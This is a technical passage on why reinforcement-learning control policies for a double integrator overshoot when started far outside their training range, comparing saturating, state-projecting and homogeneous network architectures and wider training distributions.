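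An engineer can also build the speed limit into the architecture. In the flight controllers of *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization*, one network outputs a pitch-rate command limited to 20 degrees per second, and another moves the control surface to follow it. This design resembles Teel's nested saturations. Saturation of the first network's output is useful here because it keeps the commanded rate within a range the second network can handle.

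### Architectures that discard the length of the state

Some recent architectures keep large inputs from reaching the deeper layers by removing their length. SimbaV2 (2025), a design for training large reinforcement-learning networks stably, normalises the inputs, appends a constant $c$ and divides the resulting vector by its length. On the double integrator, this gives the network three numbers:

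$$\frac{(\hat p,\ \hat v,\ c)}{\sqrt{\hat p^2 + \hat v^2 + c^2}}.$$

The constant preserves some information about distance. Without it, $(4, -1)$ and $(40, -10)$ would become the same point. With $c = 3$ and inputs already in normalised units, the third number is 0.6 at norm 4, 0.075 at norm 40 and 0.0075 at norm 400. The action can therefore depend on distance near the target, but far away it depends almost entirely on direction.

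This is the same kind of limit as in a tanh network, but it arises without tanh. The boundary again approaches rays from the origin, and a sloping ray again produces overshoot from far enough away. The projection keeps distance information longer than a saturated neuron, since the third number falls as $1/l$ while a tanh neuron approaches its limit exponentially. Training over a wide range could in principle use that information, but the projection alone doesn't make the network act correctly at 40 units.

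Clipping the position leaves the velocity unchanged, so the network can still respond when a distant mass is moving too fast. Projecting the state shrinks position and velocity together, so $(400, -100)$ and $(40, -10)$ become almost the same input, although the mass should brake in the first state and accelerate in the second.

*Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* uses a tanh in the first layer to limit how much an unusual state seen during training can disturb the network. The bound on the difference between two outputs is fixed for tanh neurons, but for ReLU neurons it grows with the distance between the inputs.

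A bounded output isn't necessarily a correct one, and the remedy deliberately introduces the property that Zhang and colleagues blame for degradation.

The full method also normalises the first layer's weighted sums before they reach the tanh:

$$z = \tanh\big(\mathrm{AvgRNorm}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(Ws + b))\big).$$

Layer normalisation subtracts the average across the layer and divides by the spread. The second normalisation scales the results to an average size of 0.1. The tanh of 0.1 is 0.0997, so a typical neuron is almost exactly linear. Even a neuron whose pre-activation is five times the average size outputs 0.46 instead of 0.5. The tanh therefore hardly saturates at any distance, and the normalisation is the main limit on the inputs.

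It also removes the length of the state. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(l\,Wd + b) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(Wd + b/l),$$

so the biases carry all the information about distance, and their effect fades as $1/l$. With no first-layer biases, the action would depend only on direction even inside the training range. The network would then have straight boundaries everywhere although its tanh neurons never saturate, which is further evidence that saturation isn't the only way to lose information about distance.

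The paper also claims that the tanh makes training gradients less variable. However, its theorem compares only upper bounds on the variance with and without the tanh, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller variance. The paper reports strong results on simulated robots, but they measure how well the full method learns, including its extra connections between layers and a different way of estimating value. They don't establish how any one part behaves from distant starting states.

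### Networks that respect the scaling law

Removing length causes problems because it shrinks position and velocity by the same factor, while the minimum-time curve keeps its shape only if position shrinks by the square of the factor for velocity. Polyakov (2023) developed homogeneous networks, which respect this kind of unequal scaling. He proved that they can approximate functions with a given scaling symmetry everywhere, not just on a bounded region, and described how to convert an ordinary network into a homogeneous one.

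For the double integrator, the idea takes only a few lines. Define the size of a state as

$$N = \sqrt{|p| + v^2/10},$$

and give an ordinary network the rescaled inputs

$$q = \frac{p}{N^2},\qquad w = \frac{v}{N}.$$

If position grows by a factor of $\lambda^2$ and velocity by a factor of $\lambda$, then $N$ grows by a factor of $\lambda$, and $q$ and $w$ stay the same. A mass at rest at 4 units and one at rest at 40 both give $(q, w) = (1, 0)$. The states $(4, -3.16)$ and $(40, -10)$ both give $(0.8, -1.41)$, and the correct action is the same for both.

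Every state other than the origin now lies on one closed curve, $|q| + w^2/10 = 1$. The whole braking curve for a mass to the right of the target becomes the single point $(0.5, -2.24)$, and the curve on the left becomes $(-0.5, 2.24)$. The network only has to change sign at these two points, so one tanh neuron is enough:

$$a = -5\tanh\big(K(q + 0.224\,w)\big).$$

For any positive $K$, this action changes sign exactly on the minimum-time parabola, at every distance. With a large $K$, the action is close to full force on both sides of the parabola. The impossibility result for ordinary tanh networks doesn't apply, because the inputs to the neuron no longer grow with the state.

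Training within 4 units can then teach the policy to brake from 400. Errors carry over too, but they don't grow relative to the starting distance. If the learned curve leaves only 95 per cent of the necessary stopping distance, the mass overshoots by 2.6 per cent of its starting distance, which is about 0.1 units from 4, 1 unit from 40 and 10 units from 400. The relative extra cost is the same at every distance, so by that measure the policy doesn't degrade.

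The method's inputs are undefined at the target, where $N$ is zero. Very close to the target, the action would switch rapidly between large forces instead of shrinking toward zero. Giving $N$ a small minimum value fixes this, because the network then behaves like an ordinary one near the target.

A more serious limitation is that the engineer has to know the scaling law, and the law has to hold over the whole range. Suppose air resistance slows the mass by 0.1 units per second squared for each unit of speed. On a trip from 4 units, the top speed is about 4.5 units per second, and the resistance is below a tenth of the actuator's full force. Without friction, a trip from 400 units would reach about 45 units per second, a speed at which the resistance would nearly equal the actuator's full force. The policy would then brake far too early, because the scaling law, which was nearly accurate in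 training, no longer holds at that distance.

Homogeneous networks therefore remove the limit for the ideal double integrator by using knowledge of the physics in place of the missing data. They also provide the clearest test of the structural explanation. An experimenter could train ordinary and homogeneous networks with the same algorithm and the same starts within 4 units, then release the mass from 40 units. If only the ordinary networks overshot by a growing share of the distance, the cause would be the form of the network rather than the algorithm. Reinforcement learning would still have to find the two switching points, and the algebra doesn't guarantee that it would.

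### Wider training ranges

The most direct remedy is to start training from a wider range of states. In walker experiments by Reda and colleagues, training on the full range of joint angles prevented most of the performance loss without changing the algorithm or network shape, so the narrow training data was the main cause.

On the double integrator, training on a wider range should move the overshoot to farther starts but not prevent it. If, as before, the network's boundary follows the parabola up to the switching point for the farthest training start and then continues along the tangent, the overshoot as a share of the starting distance depends only on the ratio of the new starting distance to the farthest one in training.

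| Start, as a multiple of the farthest training start | Overshoot, share of distance | Training up to 10 units | Training up to 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 1.0 from 20 | 4.0 from 80 |
| 4 | 17% | 6.8 from 40 | 27 from 160 |
| 10 | 36% | 36 from 100 | 145 from 400 |

Training from starting points four times as far away moves the limit outward by the same factor. This solves the problem in practice if the system can never start more than 40 units away, but it isn't enough if the starting distance has no known maximum.

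A wider range also makes training harder. If starting positions are spread evenly between −40 and 40, only a tenth of them lie within 4 units of the target. Distant trips then dominate the objective. When the reward is minus the distance to the target, without discounting, the best trip from 40 units accumulates 32 times the penalty of the best trip from 4. Reducing the penalty from 40 by 1 per cent therefore adds as much reward as reducing the penalty from 4 by 32 per cent, so a policy can gain reward overall while it becomes worse near the target. Drawing more starts from near the target, or dividing each trip's penalty by the lowest achievable from the same start, would reduce this imbalance.

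The starting velocities matter as much as the positions. On the fastest trip from 40 units, the mass should begin to brake at about $(20, -14)$. A policy that starts at rest must accelerate for 2.8 seconds before it can learn when to brake, and a poor policy may never reach that position at the right speed. Starting some episodes in states like this one, with the mass already moving, trains the policy directly on braking from high speed. It also covers the effects of shoves and other disturbances, which starts from rest leave out.
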